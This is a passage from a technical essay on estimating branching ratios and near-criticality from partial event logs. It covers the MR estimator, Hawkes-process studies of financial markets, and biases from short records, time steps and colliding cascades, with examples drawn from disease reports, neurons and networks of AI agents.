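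Without α, the operator can't calculate the external input h either. An estimate of 0.9 means that 10% of events begin outside the network, but converting that share to events per step requires the true event rate. With one logged event per step, h is 0.1 divided by α, which is 10 if the log holds 1% of events and 100 if it holds 0.1%.

The estimate also doesn't use any record of which message triggered which, so an operator can learn from it that the network is near-critical, but not which agents or channels are responsible. Spitzner and colleagues point out that the analyst measures τ, the persistence of activity, and that m is an interpretation of how that persistence arises. If something other than cascades makes activity persist, the fitted m may have little to do with how many messages each message triggers.

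### Tests on simulations and disease reports

Simulations offer the cleanest test because the true m is known. In the simulated network with m = 0.99, where the lag-one estimate fell as low as 0.02, Wilting and Priesemann report that the MR estimator gave the correct value from 100 units, from 10 and even from one. It also worked in the Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld model. One unit can be enough because every unit in such a network behaves much like every other. Estimating m from a single AI agent in a varied population would be much riskier.

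They tested the estimator on real data from the weekly German measles reports, which they trusted because schools and child care facilities support strict reporting and the symptoms are easy to recognise. On the full series, the lag-one and MR estimates agreed. Random deletions lowered the lag-one estimate but left the MR estimate about the same.

Measles cases rise and fall with the seasons, which adds a yearly wave to the slopes, so Wilting and Priesemann added a cosine with a 52-week period to the fitted curve. An operator could account for the daily rhythm of office hours in much the same way.

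This is good evidence that the estimator works with random deletion when the underlying process is messier than the model, but it isn't evidence about real underreporting, because the deletions were designed to meet the sampling assumptions. If doctors test more people during an outbreak, the share of cases reported rises with the number of cases, and the proof no longer applies.

They also compared three diseases in Germany, again from weekly reports:

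| Disease | Estimated m | Wilting and Priesemann's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | 0.98 | Highly infectious |
| Measles | 0.88 | Held down by a vaccination rate of about 97% |
| Invasive MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection | 0 | Little transmission in Germany so far |

The order is plausible, but the values weren't checked against independent measurements of m, such as contact tracing. The values also depend on how the analyst removes slow changes. The norovirus and measles fits included a yearly cosine, while for MRSA a three-year moving average was subtracted before the slopes were computed.

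The widest test used the World Health Organization's yearly measles counts from 1980 to 2014. Of 194 countries, 124 passed the rejection tests. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.93 and, as expected, tended to be lower in countries with higher vaccination rates. This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but it is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.34.

These yearly figures also probably don't measure how many people each patient infects. Measles takes about two weeks to pass between people, so a yearly step contains about 25 generations. The German estimate of 0.88 per week would shrink to about 0.001 over a year. A yearly value of 0.93 must therefore reflect something slower, perhaps gradual changes in vaccination or reporting. These 124 countries shouldn't be counted as 124 confirmations of the method. The thinned German series is a much better test, even though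 it covers only one disease in one country.

### Why Kalman filtering struggles

Engineers often use a Kalman filter to infer a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter needs a model of how the hidden quantity changes and how noisy the measurements are. If the analyst doesn't know the model's parameters, an algorithm called expectation maximisation can estimate them by alternating between reconstructing the hidden quantity with the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit the reconstruction.

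The filter looks well suited to a partial log when each step contains many logged events. It assumes that both kinds of noise are Gaussian (follow a bell curve), which is a fair approximation in that case. In a sparse log, most steps contain zero or one event, and a bell curve describes such counts poorly.

Wilting and Priesemann compared the two methods on simulated branching processes with m = 0.99:

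| Share of events logged | Kalman filter with expectation maximisation | MR estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Converged after about 80 hours | Correct after 0.43 seconds |
| 0.1% | Severely biased after 10 hours | Correct |
| 0.01% | Settled on a biased value | Correct |

They blame the Gaussian assumption, but slow convergence may also have contributed. In the 0.1% case, the estimate was still rising slowly, and they acknowledge that it might have reached the right value after several weeks of computing. The algorithm also had to estimate the external input, the sampling fraction and both noise levels along with m, and errors in one can compensate for errors in another.

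The running times come from one Python implementation and would differ with other software. The comparison also doesn't rule out every method that reconstructs hidden activity. A model that treated the log as a random sample of whole events, instead of adding Gaussian noise, would avoid the main objection, but Wilting and Priesemann didn't test one.

### The public toolbox

Spitzner and colleagues' Python package, MR. Estimator, takes a series of counts as input. In their worked example, they simulated ten runs of 20,000 steps with m = 0.98, kept 5% of the events, and recovered the true value of m. Version 0.2.0 came out in June 2025, according to the package's *Changelog*.

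An operator shouldn't rely on the package's default settings. They fit a curve with an added constant because recordings of neurons often seem to need one, but Wilting and Priesemann (2018) treated a clear need for that constant as a reason to reject the record. Fitting the curve with and without the constant, as the worked example does, at least shows any disagreement between the two fits. The changelog mentions only one automatic consistency check, added in 2019, so an operator who wants the full set of rejection tests may have to program the others.

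If the data consist of several recordings, such as one per day, the user must also choose how to combine them. One option computes the slopes within each recording, using that recording's own average, and then averages the slopes. This allows for busier and quieter days but gives biased results when the recordings are short. The other uses a single average for all recordings, which works better for short ones but assumes that the expected level of activity never changes. The two options can give very different values of τ, and Spitzner and colleagues recommend comparing them.

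The package calculates error bars by resampling whole recordings, ideally about 100 of them. An operator with one long log can cut it into chunks and treat each as a recording. The default intervals are 75% intervals rather than the usual 95%, so about one in four will miss the true value even if every assumption holds.

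## Slow outside drive mistaken for cascading

The MR estimator measures only how slowly activity fades, and activity can fade slowly without cascades. If users send more requests in the afternoon than at night, the agents' traffic rises and falls slowly even if no agent ever triggers another. The estimate then wrongly indicates cascading, which is the most serious objection to using the estimator on a real log.

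Suppose 500 agents answer users' questions and never write to each other. Each request leads to one message, so m = 0 and every cascade is a single message. The operator's log holds 10% of the messages. The logged rate follows a smooth daily wave around an average of 10 messages per minute, from 2 at night to 18 in the afternoon. The wave contributes half its squared height, 8²/2 = 32, to the variance of the counts, and chance contributes another 10. The wave barely changes from one minute to the next, so the slope at lag 1 is 32/42, or 0.76. At a lag of k minutes it is

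r_k = 0.76 × cos(2πk/1440),

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The slope is still 0.74 after one hour and 0.66 after two. Fitting b·m^k to the first two hours gives an m of about 0.9988, which implies an average cascade of more than 800 messages.

Logging every message would raise the first slope to 0.97, but it would not change the estimate of m, because the slopes would still fall at the same rate.

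### Rejecting suspicious records

Wilting and Priesemann's rejection tests should detect the daily wave. The exponential curve b·m^k is steepest at the start and then flattens, while a cosine starts flat and then steepens. A straight line therefore fits the first two hours better than the exponential does, which is one of their grounds for rejecting the exponential fit.

Irregular input is harder to detect. Suppose the rate of requests drifts at random, and any departure from its average shrinks by 1% per minute. The slopes then fall by a factor of exactly 0.99 per lag, as they would in a network with m = 0.99. No test of the slopes' shape can distinguish the two cases, however long the record. Passing the tests is therefore fairly weak evidence that cascades make activity persist.

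Rejection also leaves the operator with no estimate, as it did for 70 countries in the worldwide measles data. The operator would probably lose the estimate during unusual surges of outside activity, when it might matter most.

### Subtracting what repeats

When changes in input repeat, an analyst can remove them with the method de Heuvel and colleagues showed in *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input*. The analyst divides the record into comparable stretches, called trials, such as days. With days as trials, the analyst averages the logged activity for each minute of the day over all days, subtracts that average from each day's count for that minute, and runs the MR estimator on what remains.

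This works because the average day follows the same equation as each single day. If the input at minute t is h(t) every day, then

expected A(t+1) = m × A(t) + h(t)

holds for both. Subtracting one from the other cancels h(t), so a departure from the average day shrinks by a factor of m per step. In a partial log, the factor b now varies over the day, because the size of the fluctuations does, but it still doesn't depend on the lag. Averaging over the day therefore leaves slopes of the form b·m^k. For the 500 agents above, subtracting the average day leaves only chance variation, and the slopes scatter around zero, as they should.

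The correction needs many comparable trials. De Heuvel and colleagues simulated 1% logs of networks whose input temporarily doubled, with trials 100 times as long as the autocorrelation time, τ. With 10 trials, the estimates of τ were right on average but had a standard deviation of about 10%. With about 200 trials, this fell to about 2%. The trials needn't be identical. In other simulations, the results hardly changed when the start of the surge shifted by less than τ or its height varied by up to a fifth of the normal input. But the correction can't remove a surge that happens only once, such as a product launch. The method also assumes that m is constant throughout.

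The correction made little difference to 11 sets of recordings, most with 300 trials, from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. In one example, average activity tripled during the trial, yet across the sets the correction lowered the median τ only from 239 to 214 milliseconds. With four-millisecond steps, m falls from 0.983 to 0.981. This suggests that input that repeats with the task had little effect on the estimates, but the result doesn't address input that differs from trial to trial, such as changes in the animal's alertness. De Heuvel and colleagues also fitted these slopes with an added constant, and recordings that clearly needed one would have failed the rejection tests.

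For German reports of norovirus and measles, with each of the 18 years treated as a trial, the uncorrected estimates were too low, probably because the yearly wave pulls the slopes below zero within half a year and makes the fitted curve fall too fast. Unmodelled input can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it, depending on how the period of the wave compares with the range of lags.

The corrected values of τ were 14 weeks for norovirus and 15 weeks for measles, which correspond to m of about 0.93 and 0.94. Wilting and Priesemann's cosine correction had given m of 0.98 and 0.88 for reports from the same institute. The measles estimates are compatible, because the newer value of τ has an error of ±8 weeks. The norovirus estimates are not compatible, since an m of 0.93 implies an average cascade of about 15 cases and an m of 0.98 implies about 50. The two analyses may cover somewhat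 different years, but the method used to remove seasonal variation evidently can matter a great deal.

### The dispute over financial markets

Researchers have argued since 2012 over whether slow outside drive explains apparent near-criticality in financial markets. Both sides use the Hawkes process, in which the rate of events at time t is

rate(t) = μ(t) + m × Σ g(t − tᵢ).

The background rate μ(t) is the external input per unit of time. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The kernel g describes how an event's influence fades, and the area under it is 1, so each event directly triggers m others on average. If μ is constant and m is below 1, the average rate is μ/(1−m), as in the branching model. In that case, m is also the share of events that other events triggered. Analysts usually choose the parameters that make the observed event times most probable.

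They also have to choose a shape for the kernel. An exponential kernel has a single memory time, after which an event has little influence. A power-law kernel fades much more slowly, so an event can still trigger others days later.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares. They counted each change in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, as an event. They found that outside information accounted for 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007, so m rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. They used an exponential kernel and windows of 10 to 30 minutes, in which the background rate has little time to change.

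Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, objected that such short windows miss slow triggering. When they fitted a power-law kernel to two months of trading at a time, m stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the earlier result, they simulated markets with m = 1 in which the fastest reactions sped up over the years, as they had in real trading. Fitting an exponential kernel to 30-minute windows of the simulated data gave values of m below 1 that rose steadily, much like Filimonov and Sornette's. On this account, the earlier estimates rose because trading got faster, not because markets moved closer to instability.

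Hardiman and colleagues also argued from theory that m = 1. In a stationary Hawkes process with a constant background rate, the covariances at all lags add up to the average rate divided by (1−m)². Market activity has such long memory that this sum appears to be infinite, which under these assumptions is possible only if m = 1. But a slowly changing background rate also produces long memory. They did correct for the usual daily pattern, in which trading is busy in the morning and late afternoon and quiet around lunch, by weighting each event according to the average activity at that time of day.

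### Criticality without any triggering

In reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) tested the two-month method on data with no triggering. For each trading day, it generated independent events at a constant rate matched to the real number of price changes that day. It then joined the days into two-month records and fitted the power-law model. The true m was 0, but the estimates stayed near 1 for almost the whole 14 years. Standard checks of the model's fit did not reveal the problem.

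The false triggering came from differences between days, which an average daily pattern can't remove. The real number of price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within two months. Filimonov and Sornette also describe 18 September 2007, when the US central bank cut interest rates further than investors expected and trading jumped within minutes. The cause was external, but the method would count much of the jump as self-excitation.

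Smaller changes were enough to mislead the fit when they joined two simulated records:

| First and second half of the record | Estimated m |
|---|---|
| m = 0.5, then m = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| m = 0.5, then m = 0.2 | 1.0 |
| m = 0.5 throughout, background rates 40% apart | 0.9 |
| m = 0.5 throughout, background rates 60% apart | 1.0 |

The estimate was never below the higher of the two true values, because the fit treats the busier half as a long burst of triggering. An analyst might expect it to fall between them.

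Filimonov and Sornette found false clustering in the time stamps too. In 2002, the exchange sent out price changes in bundles about a second apart, but Hardiman and colleagues treated the times as accurate to a millisecond. In a simulation of independent events, such bundling alone produced an estimated m of 0.86. A message log that writes its entries in batches could show the same false clustering.

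Filimonov and Sornette also argued that Hardiman and colleagues' fitting procedure had settled on the wrong solution. For March and April 2001, a wider search found a better fit with m = 0.08 instead of 1.11. Even with the wider search, estimates from about 2006 on fluctuated between 0.8 and 1.1. Filimonov and Sornette attributed these high values to the other biases.

The reply shows that the two-month method can't establish criticality, but it doesn't show that markets are far from critical. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that short windows bias m downward, because they leave out triggers from before the window and so tend to miss slow triggering. Long windows tend to count slow outside drive as triggering.

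Hardiman and Bouchaud then proposed an estimator that needs no kernel, in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014). Over long windows, the variance of the event count divided by its mean approaches 1/(1−m)², so a ratio of 100 implies m = 0.9. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), this method again put the market close to criticality. But the method doesn't answer the objection, because a changing background rate also raises the variance. Missing events also lower the estimate. If a log kept a random 10% of events, the ratio of 100 would fall to 10.9 and the estimate of m to 0.70.

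### Letting the background rate vary

Later methods estimate the background rate along with m. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) compared background curves of different flexibility on market data. In two trading sessions with large changes in background, a curve that was too smooth gave branching ratios of 0.89 and 0.84, while a more flexible one gave 0.54 and 0.47. Earlier estimates for E-mini futures and the euro–dollar exchange rate had approached 1 as the window grew. In *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020) controlled for changes in outside input and found that the estimates depended little on the window and were usually far from 1.

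That supports Filimonov and Sornette, though Sornette co-wrote both papers. But if the background curve is flexible enough to follow every burst, the fit will attribute real cascades to outside input, and m will come out too low. *Cox-Hawkes* (2022) treats the background as a random smooth function, which lets the data help determine its shape. But it requires m to be between 0 and 1, so it can't detect a network that has become supercritical.

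Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, considers that omission dangerous. He simulated records in which m was 0.65 except for a spell at 1.35 that lasted eight times the memory of the process. Fitting a constant m gave a median estimate of 0.96, although m averaged only 0.79 over time. An estimate just below 1 can therefore come from a steady near-critical network, from changing outside input, or from a network that was briefly supercritical and has since become subcritical.

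His method compares four explanations of a burst: no special episode, a temporary rise in m, a temporary rise in the background rate, or both. It picks the one that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters. Timing distinguishes these explanations, because triggered events follow their triggers at characteristic delays and outside events don't. In simulations, the method detected 71% of the supercritical spells. When the background rate had risen fivefold instead, it wrongly reported a supercritical spell in only 0.5% of records.

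These figures assume that the analyst knows the memory time. In a related test that considered only changes in m, assuming a memory twice as long as the true one raised false alarms during outside surges from 4% to 34%. If the outside rate changes as quickly as events trigger one another, the analyst can't separate the two explanations from the data alone and needs other information. Small excursions are also hard to detect. A 50% chance of detecting m = 1.05 requires about 2,000 events within the episode, so Sornette warns that failing to detect an excursion is not evidence that the system stayed subcritical.

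One test applied a version of the method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. One traveller had brought in the virus, so there was no further outside input to estimate, and earlier research had measured the delay between linked cases. With m held constant, the estimate was 1.77, which suggests sustained growth. When m could vary over time, the method attributed 27.5 further cases to the traveller, compared with 26 from contact tracing. It estimated m at 3.9 for patients who fell ill from 17 to 27 May and about 0.05 for later ones. The documented infections also show that transmission had collapsed by then.

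An operator can sometimes measure the outside drive directly. Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024), in *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions*, did this for 397 YouTube live streams. They labelled the emotions in the chat messages and in the video's transcript, and let the transcript raise the background rate. They found that other viewers' messages drove emotional messages about four times as strongly as the video did. The transcript leaves out anything viewers saw but nobody said aloud, so some of the influence attributed to other viewers may come from the video. For AI agents, a log of incoming user requests would measure the outside drive more completely.

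None of this solves missing events. De Heuvel and colleagues noted in 2020 that other methods for handling changing input did not account for subsampling, and Sornette's simulations also use complete records. His method depends on the delays between events and their triggers, and a sparse random log rarely records both. Subtracting the average trial handles both changing input and missing events, but only when the input repeats.

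### Errors that cancel

Missing events push the lag-one estimate down, and slow outside drive usually pushes it up, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose m is 0.5 and a log that records 10% of messages averages 10 per minute. With steady input, the lag-one estimate would be 0.06. If the logged rate swings between about 6 and 14 per minute over the day, the estimate would be 0.50, which matches m only by accident.

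An operator who then fixed only one of the errors would get a worse answer:

| Method | Estimate (true m = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Lag-one, 10% log | 0.50 |
| Lag-one, complete log | 0.94 |
| Lag-one, 10% log, average day subtracted | 0.06 |
| MR estimator, 10% log | about 0.999 |
| MR estimator, 10% log, average day subtracted | 0.50 |

The last row assumes a long record of comparable days. The first row would change with the size of the daily swing, so a quiet holiday week could make the network look much more stable even though m was still 0.5.

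## Short records, time bins and colliding cascades

Even if outside input is steady and the log is a fair random sample, the estimate of the branching ratio, m, can be wrong. The record may be too short, the time bins may not match the generation time, cascades may collide, or the agents may differ so much that no single m describes them.

### How much data the slopes need

For a sparse log covering T time steps, the chance error on each slope is roughly 1/√T, or 0.01 for a week of one-minute steps. For the 1% log with m = 0.9, the first slope (0.045) is well above this error, but by lag 20 the slopes have fallen below it.

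Fitting many slopes together gives a better result than using any one of them. If the errors at different lags are independent, as they nearly are in such a sparse log, a week of data gives a standard error of about 0.02 for m. The operator would typically get an estimate between 0.88 and 0.92, which implies an average cascade of about 8 to 12 events. A single day would not be enough, because the error on each slope would be 0.026 and even the first slope would be hard to distinguish from noise.

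Sparser logs need much longer records. In a very sparse log, the slopes are proportional to the sampling fraction, α, but the errors are not, so halving α requires four times as many steps for the same accuracy. A 0.1% log of the same network would need to cover nearly two years to match one week of the 1% log.

A theoretical limit has the same form. Dalle and De Castro (2021), in *Minimax Estimation of Partially-Observed Vector AutoRegressions*, studied a model of delays spreading through a railway network, where a train reveals congestion only on the stretch of line it is using. In their model, the state of each part of the network depends on the states of a few other parts one step earlier, plus noise. An observer sees each part in each step with probability p. They showed that the smallest error any method can achieve is roughly proportional to s/(p√T), where s is the largest number of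 parts that directly influence any one part and T is the number of steps recorded. Halving p therefore again requires a record four times as long to keep the same error.

This limit applies to estimating every link in the network, which is harder than estimating a single m, so it doesn't strictly apply to the MR estimator. But it suggests how to choose between logs with the same number of messages. By this formula, a 10% log of ten days has about three times the error of a complete log of one day, so the complete log is the better choice if one day is much longer than the autocorrelation time, τ.

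Dalle and De Castro also found that the estimate becomes much more variable when the level of observation noise is unknown, because the analyst then has to leave out lag zero, where the noise enters. The MR estimator leaves out lag zero too, so working without α probably makes it less precise. Near the critical point, Dalle and De Castro's theory barely constrains the error, because the lower limit falls to zero while the upper limit grows without bound.

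### Why short records make networks look safer

Short records push the estimate of m down, in addition to causing chance errors in either direction. The analyst measures fluctuations from the record's own average, because the true average is unknown. If the record covers a busy spell, its average is also high, so the busy spell looks normal. This makes the slopes too low at every lag, and they can become negative at long lags. The fitted curve then falls too fast, which makes the estimates of τ and m too small.

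Levina and colleagues illustrate the first step with simulated series that have a variance of 1 and a τ of 10 steps. On average, the measured variance is only about 0.45 from 20 steps and 0.83 from 100 steps.

For a branching process, Spitzner and colleagues derive an approximate size for the bias:

estimated τ / true τ ≈ 1/(1 + 4τ/T),

with τ and T both in time steps. A record ten times as long as τ gives about 71% of the true value, and one a hundred times as long gives 96%. The average cascade is nearly proportional to τ when m is close to 1, so it shrinks by about the same factor.

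If m is 0.99 and each step lasts one minute, τ is about 100 minutes. A month of data then gives an estimated average cascade of 99 events, close to the true 100, but a single day gives 78. An operator who switched from monthly to daily estimates to notice changes sooner would think the network had become more stable when it hadn't changed. *Embedding optimization reveals long-lasting history dependence in neural spiking activity* reports a similar effect for a related measure of memory in neurons. Estimates from three-minute recordings were only about 75% of the true timescale, and the paper recommends comparing recordings of similar length.

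One remedy is to use a single average for all recordings instead of one for each, which the toolbox offers as an option. In simulations with 50 recordings, Spitzner and colleagues got precise estimates this way even when each recording was only about ten times as long as τ. But if some days really are busier than others, the differences look like slow fluctuations, and the estimate may be too high.

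Zeraati, Engel and Levina (2022) avoid this choice in *A flexible Bayesian framework for unbiased estimation of timescales*. Their method guesses a value of τ and uses it to simulate data with the same length, number of recordings, average and variance as the real data. It then computes the autocorrelations of both datasets in the same way and keeps the guess if they are close. It repeats this over many rounds with an increasingly strict threshold, and the guesses kept at the end give a range of plausible values for τ. Because the simulated data are as short as the real data, the same bias distorts both autocorrelations, so a close match is evidence that the guess is near the true τ.

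They tested the method on a simulated network of 10,000 neurons with m = 0.96, recorded in 100 runs of 500 steps. It estimated τ as 24.9 ± 0.9 steps, and the true value was 24.5. Fitting a curve directly to each run would have given about 20.5, according to Spitzner and colleagues' formula. This test used complete recordings. They also simulated spike counts with random counting noise, which resembles the sampling noise in a sparse log, and estimated true timescales of 5 and 80 milliseconds as 4.7 and 80.

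The method takes a lot of computing, and its simulations must include the right kinds of noise. A direct fit may be good enough for long records, and Zeraati and colleagues' software includes a check for this. The method also can't supply information that a short record lacks. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* applied it to recordings from monkeys, and still selected the longer trials to narrow the uncertainty.

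A faster alternative is to choose the τ that makes the observed series most probable. In simulations of 100 to 500 time points, *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* found this more accurate than fitting the autocorrelations directly. Unless the model includes sampling noise, though, the calculation relies mainly on neighbouring steps, so on a partial log it will underestimate τ for the same reason as the lag-one estimate does.

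### Choosing the time step

The estimate of m also depends on how well the time step matches the generation time. Pausch (2021), in *From Neuronal Spikes to Avalanches*, shows by how much, using a branching model in continuous time. Each active event lasts for a random time, 1/s on average, before its offspring replace it. If it leaves m offspring on average, excess activity fades at a rate of s(1 − m). An analyst who divides the record into steps of length Δt will therefore get

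estimated m = exp(−s(1 − m)Δt) ≈ 1 − sΔt(1 − m).

This is close to the true m only if Δt = 1/s, which is the generation time.

Suppose each message triggers 0.9 others on average, with an average delay of five minutes. The excess then fades by about 2% per minute and τ is 50 minutes, whatever the time step.

| Time step | Estimated m | Implied average cascade (events) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.9997 | 3,000 |
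| 1 minute | 0.98 | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 0.30 | 1.4 |

Only the five-minute estimate gives the number of messages that each message triggers. An operator who doesn't know the generation time should report τ, or at least report m with its time step.

Neuroscientists often set the time step to the average interval between recorded spikes. Pausch compared this interval with how long a neuron stays active in his model. For most of the recordings from live rats, the step should have been about ten times longer, while for cell cultures the usual choice was roughly right.

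This rule has another problem with partial logs, because the average interval depends on α. If the network in the table sends ten messages per minute, the average interval in a full log is six seconds and the estimated m is 0.998. In a 1% log, the interval is ten minutes and the estimate is 0.82. Choosing the time step this way therefore reintroduces the sampling effect that the MR estimator normally removes.

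Pausch proposes avoiding time steps and estimating both s and m from the exact intervals between spikes. However, keeping only 50% or 10% of the spikes in his simulations changed the result, so his method lacks the main advantage of the MR estimator. For a message log, measuring the delays between messages and their replies directly would be simpler, though these delays may vary a lot between AI agents.

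### When cascades collide

In the branching model, events always trigger offspring independently, but in a real network two events may trigger the same unit at the same time. If the sales agent and the support agent both ask the stock agent about an item, it may answer them with one message. Two triggers then produce one event, which physicists call coalescence.

Zierenberg, Wilting and colleagues (2019), in *Description of spreading dynamics by microscopic network models and macroscopic branching processes*, worked out the effect for a network of N units, each of which is either active or silent in a given step. An active unit activates every other unit with the same small probability, chosen so that it would activate m units on average if nothing else were happening. If a is the share of units active now, the expected share in the next step of a large network is

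1 − exp(−(h/N + ma)),

where h/N is the external input per unit. At low activity this is close to h/N + ma, which is the branching model. At higher activity the curve flattens, because more of the triggers reach units that something else has already activated.

The lag-one estimate fits a straight line to this curve near the usual level of activity. The slope there is m(1 − a), because an extra trigger adds an event only if it reaches a unit that would otherwise have been silent. This slope is the network-level branching ratio, which describes how fast a fluctuation fades at the current level of activity. It differs from the unit-level ratio, m, which is the average number of events that one event would trigger in a quiet network. The MR estimator also measures the network-level ratio, because it corrects for missing events but not for collisions.

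The table shows a large network in which outside input reaches 0.1% of the units in each step.

| Unit-level m | Share of units active | Network-level ratio | Share of events not started from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 1.2 | 32% | 0.82 | 0.997 |

Beyond the critical point, the network-level ratio falls as the unit-level ratio rises, so a supercritical network with m = 1.1 looks almost the same as a subcritical one with m = 0.9. But the supercritical network has already run away. Its activity is steady only because few silent units are left to activate, and it would continue even if all outside input stopped.

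An operator who knows the external input and the true level of activity can use the last column to tell the two apart. When m is 0.9, 1 minus the ratio of external input to total activity nearly equals the regression estimate. When m is 1.1, it is 0.995 while the regression gives 0.90, and a gap this large suggests that many cascades are colliding. With a partial log, the operator needs α to make this check.

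Zierenberg and colleagues point out that the right ratio depends on the question. The network-level ratio better predicts how long the current burst of activity will last. The operator needs the unit-level ratio to learn whether a single message could start a runaway cascade in a quiet network.

The difference is usually small in the brain. Zierenberg and colleagues estimate it at about 0.001 for a cortical network with m near 0.98, where only about one neuron in a thousand fires in any millisecond. It would matter more in a small network of busy agents that often combine several requests into one reply.

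They also propose fitting the curve itself instead of a straight line. In simulations, this recovered unit-level ratios of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for almost all network sizes. But the method requires complete activity records and a known shape for the curve, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for partial logs.

Another popular method, which averages the ratio of each step's activity to the previous step's, fails even when cascades don't collide. In a large network with steady outside input, activity hardly changes from one step to the next, so the average approaches 1 regardless of m. Zierenberg and colleagues note that researchers have often applied this method to recordings of neurons, where it can make a subcritical network look critical.

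### Unlike agents and several timescales

A single m describes a network well only if its units behave much alike. Suppose an operator's log holds a random 10% of the messages from two groups of agents that never write to each other. The large group sends 95 messages per step and has m = 0.5. The small group sends 5 messages per step and has m = 0.99. If triggering is random in the simplest way (Poisson), the slopes are

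r_k = 0.10 × 0.5^k + 0.20 × 0.99^k.

The small group sends only 5% of the messages but contributes about two-thirds of the total at lag zero, because its activity fluctuates much more. The average message triggers about 0.52 others, but no part of the curve shows this average.

| Lags compared | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.97 |
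| 10 and 11 | 0.99 |

With a single timescale, this ratio would be the same at every lag. The simplest check is to plot the slopes on a logarithmic scale. A single exponential gives a straight line, while a mixture gives a line that bends, falling steeply at first and then more gently. If the log is noisy, the operator can fit the short and long lags separately and see whether they give the same m. A changing outside input can produce the same bend, so the bend alone doesn't prove there are two groups.

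When groups do trigger each other, m becomes a table of how many events an event in one group triggers in another, as in Dalle and De Castro's model. Such a network is stable only if the table's largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of activity shrinks in each step. It normally controls the slopes at long lags, so an operator worried about runaway cascades should look at those slopes rather than at the average. They are also the smallest slopes and need the longest records to estimate.

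Fitting one exponential to a mixture of timescales can hide the slow part. When Zeraati and colleagues did this with simulated data that had two timescales, the single estimate fell between them. For spiking activity from a monkey's visual cortex, a model with one timescale gave 58 milliseconds, while a model with two gave 8 and 70 and matched the data better. Fitting two exponentials directly gave shorter values, 5 and 57 milliseconds, which the team attributes to the bias from finite records.

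One way to choose between one timescale and two is to compare how closely data simulated from each model can match the real autocorrelations. This method identified the correct number of timescales in three simulated cases, including one where the curve had no obvious bend. It can be inconclusive when there is little data.

Adding a constant to the fitted curve is riskier, although Spitzner and colleagues' software does this by default. In the example above, the small group's contribution falls only from 0.195 to 0.178 over the first ten lags. The fitted constant would absorb this nearly flat contribution, and the estimated m would be only a little above 0.5, hiding the near-critical group completely. Extending the fit to several hundred lags would show that the contribution slowly decays.

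Spitzner and colleagues report that, in their experience, most recordings of neurons have one dominant timescale. Wilting and Priesemann found that a single exponential fit most of their real-world records, even though the neurons in a brain differ greatly in form and function. But their tests rejected recordings whose slopes levelled off above zero, and a slow second timescale can look exactly like that.

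## Judging criticality from cascade sizes

Before the MR estimator, neuroscientists mostly judged criticality from cascade sizes. In the simplest branching model at m = 1, the number of cascades falls with size as a power law, so many researchers took a power law in recorded cascades as a sign that the brain is critical. The test needs only a list of cascade sizes, but a partial log distorts that list, and some systems that aren't critical also produce power laws.

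### Why sizes follow a power law at m = 1

We can go through a cascade one event at a time, keeping a count of the events still to check. The count starts at 1. Checking an event removes it from the count and adds the events it triggered, and the cascade is over when the count reaches 0. If m = 1, each check removes one event and adds one on average, so the count goes up and down with no trend, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

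For a cascade to have exactly s events, those events must trigger s − 1 others between them. If triggering follows a Poisson distribution, their total has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √s, so the chance of this exact total is about 1/√(2πs). The count must also stay above 0 until the last check, which happens in only one in s of these cases. Multiplying the two gives

P(s) ≈ 0.4 × s^(−3/2).

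The exponent is 3/2, so each tenfold increase in size, such as from 100 events to 1,000, makes cascades about 32 times as rare. Plotting frequency against size on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

When m is slightly below 1, the same calculation adds a factor of about e^(−λs), where λ = m − 1 − ln m, or roughly (1 − m)²/2. This factor makes cascades much larger than 1/λ very rare.

| m | Cut-off size, 1/λ (events) | Cascades of 100 events or more | Cascades of 10,000 events or more |
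|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 187 | 1.7% | Practically none |
| 0.99 | About 20,000 | 7.1% | 0.17% |
| 1 | None | 8.0% | 0.80% |

An analyst therefore needs many cascades of thousands of events each to distinguish m = 0.99 from m = 1. A small network may never produce them. In Levina and Priesemann's simulations, even critical networks had a cut-off in cascade size near the number of units. If agents behave like those units, a critical network of 500 agents would have a cut-off near 500 events, which is below the cut-off of about 770 for m = 0.95 in an unlimited network.

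### The first recordings

In 2003, Beggs and Plenz reported power laws in slices of rat cortex that they kept alive on arrays of 60 electrodes. Each electrode measured the local field potential, a voltage that combines the activity of many nearby cells. They counted each large enough dip as an event. They couldn't observe which event triggered which, so they divided time into bins of about four milliseconds and treated each unbroken run of active bins as one cascade.

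The sizes followed a power law with an exponent very close to 3/2. The durations had an exponent near 2, which the critical branching model also predicts. When a cascade began at a single electrode, an average of 1.04 electrodes were active in the next bin. After a drug blocked inhibition, the sizes no longer followed a power law, and most cascades were very small or very large.

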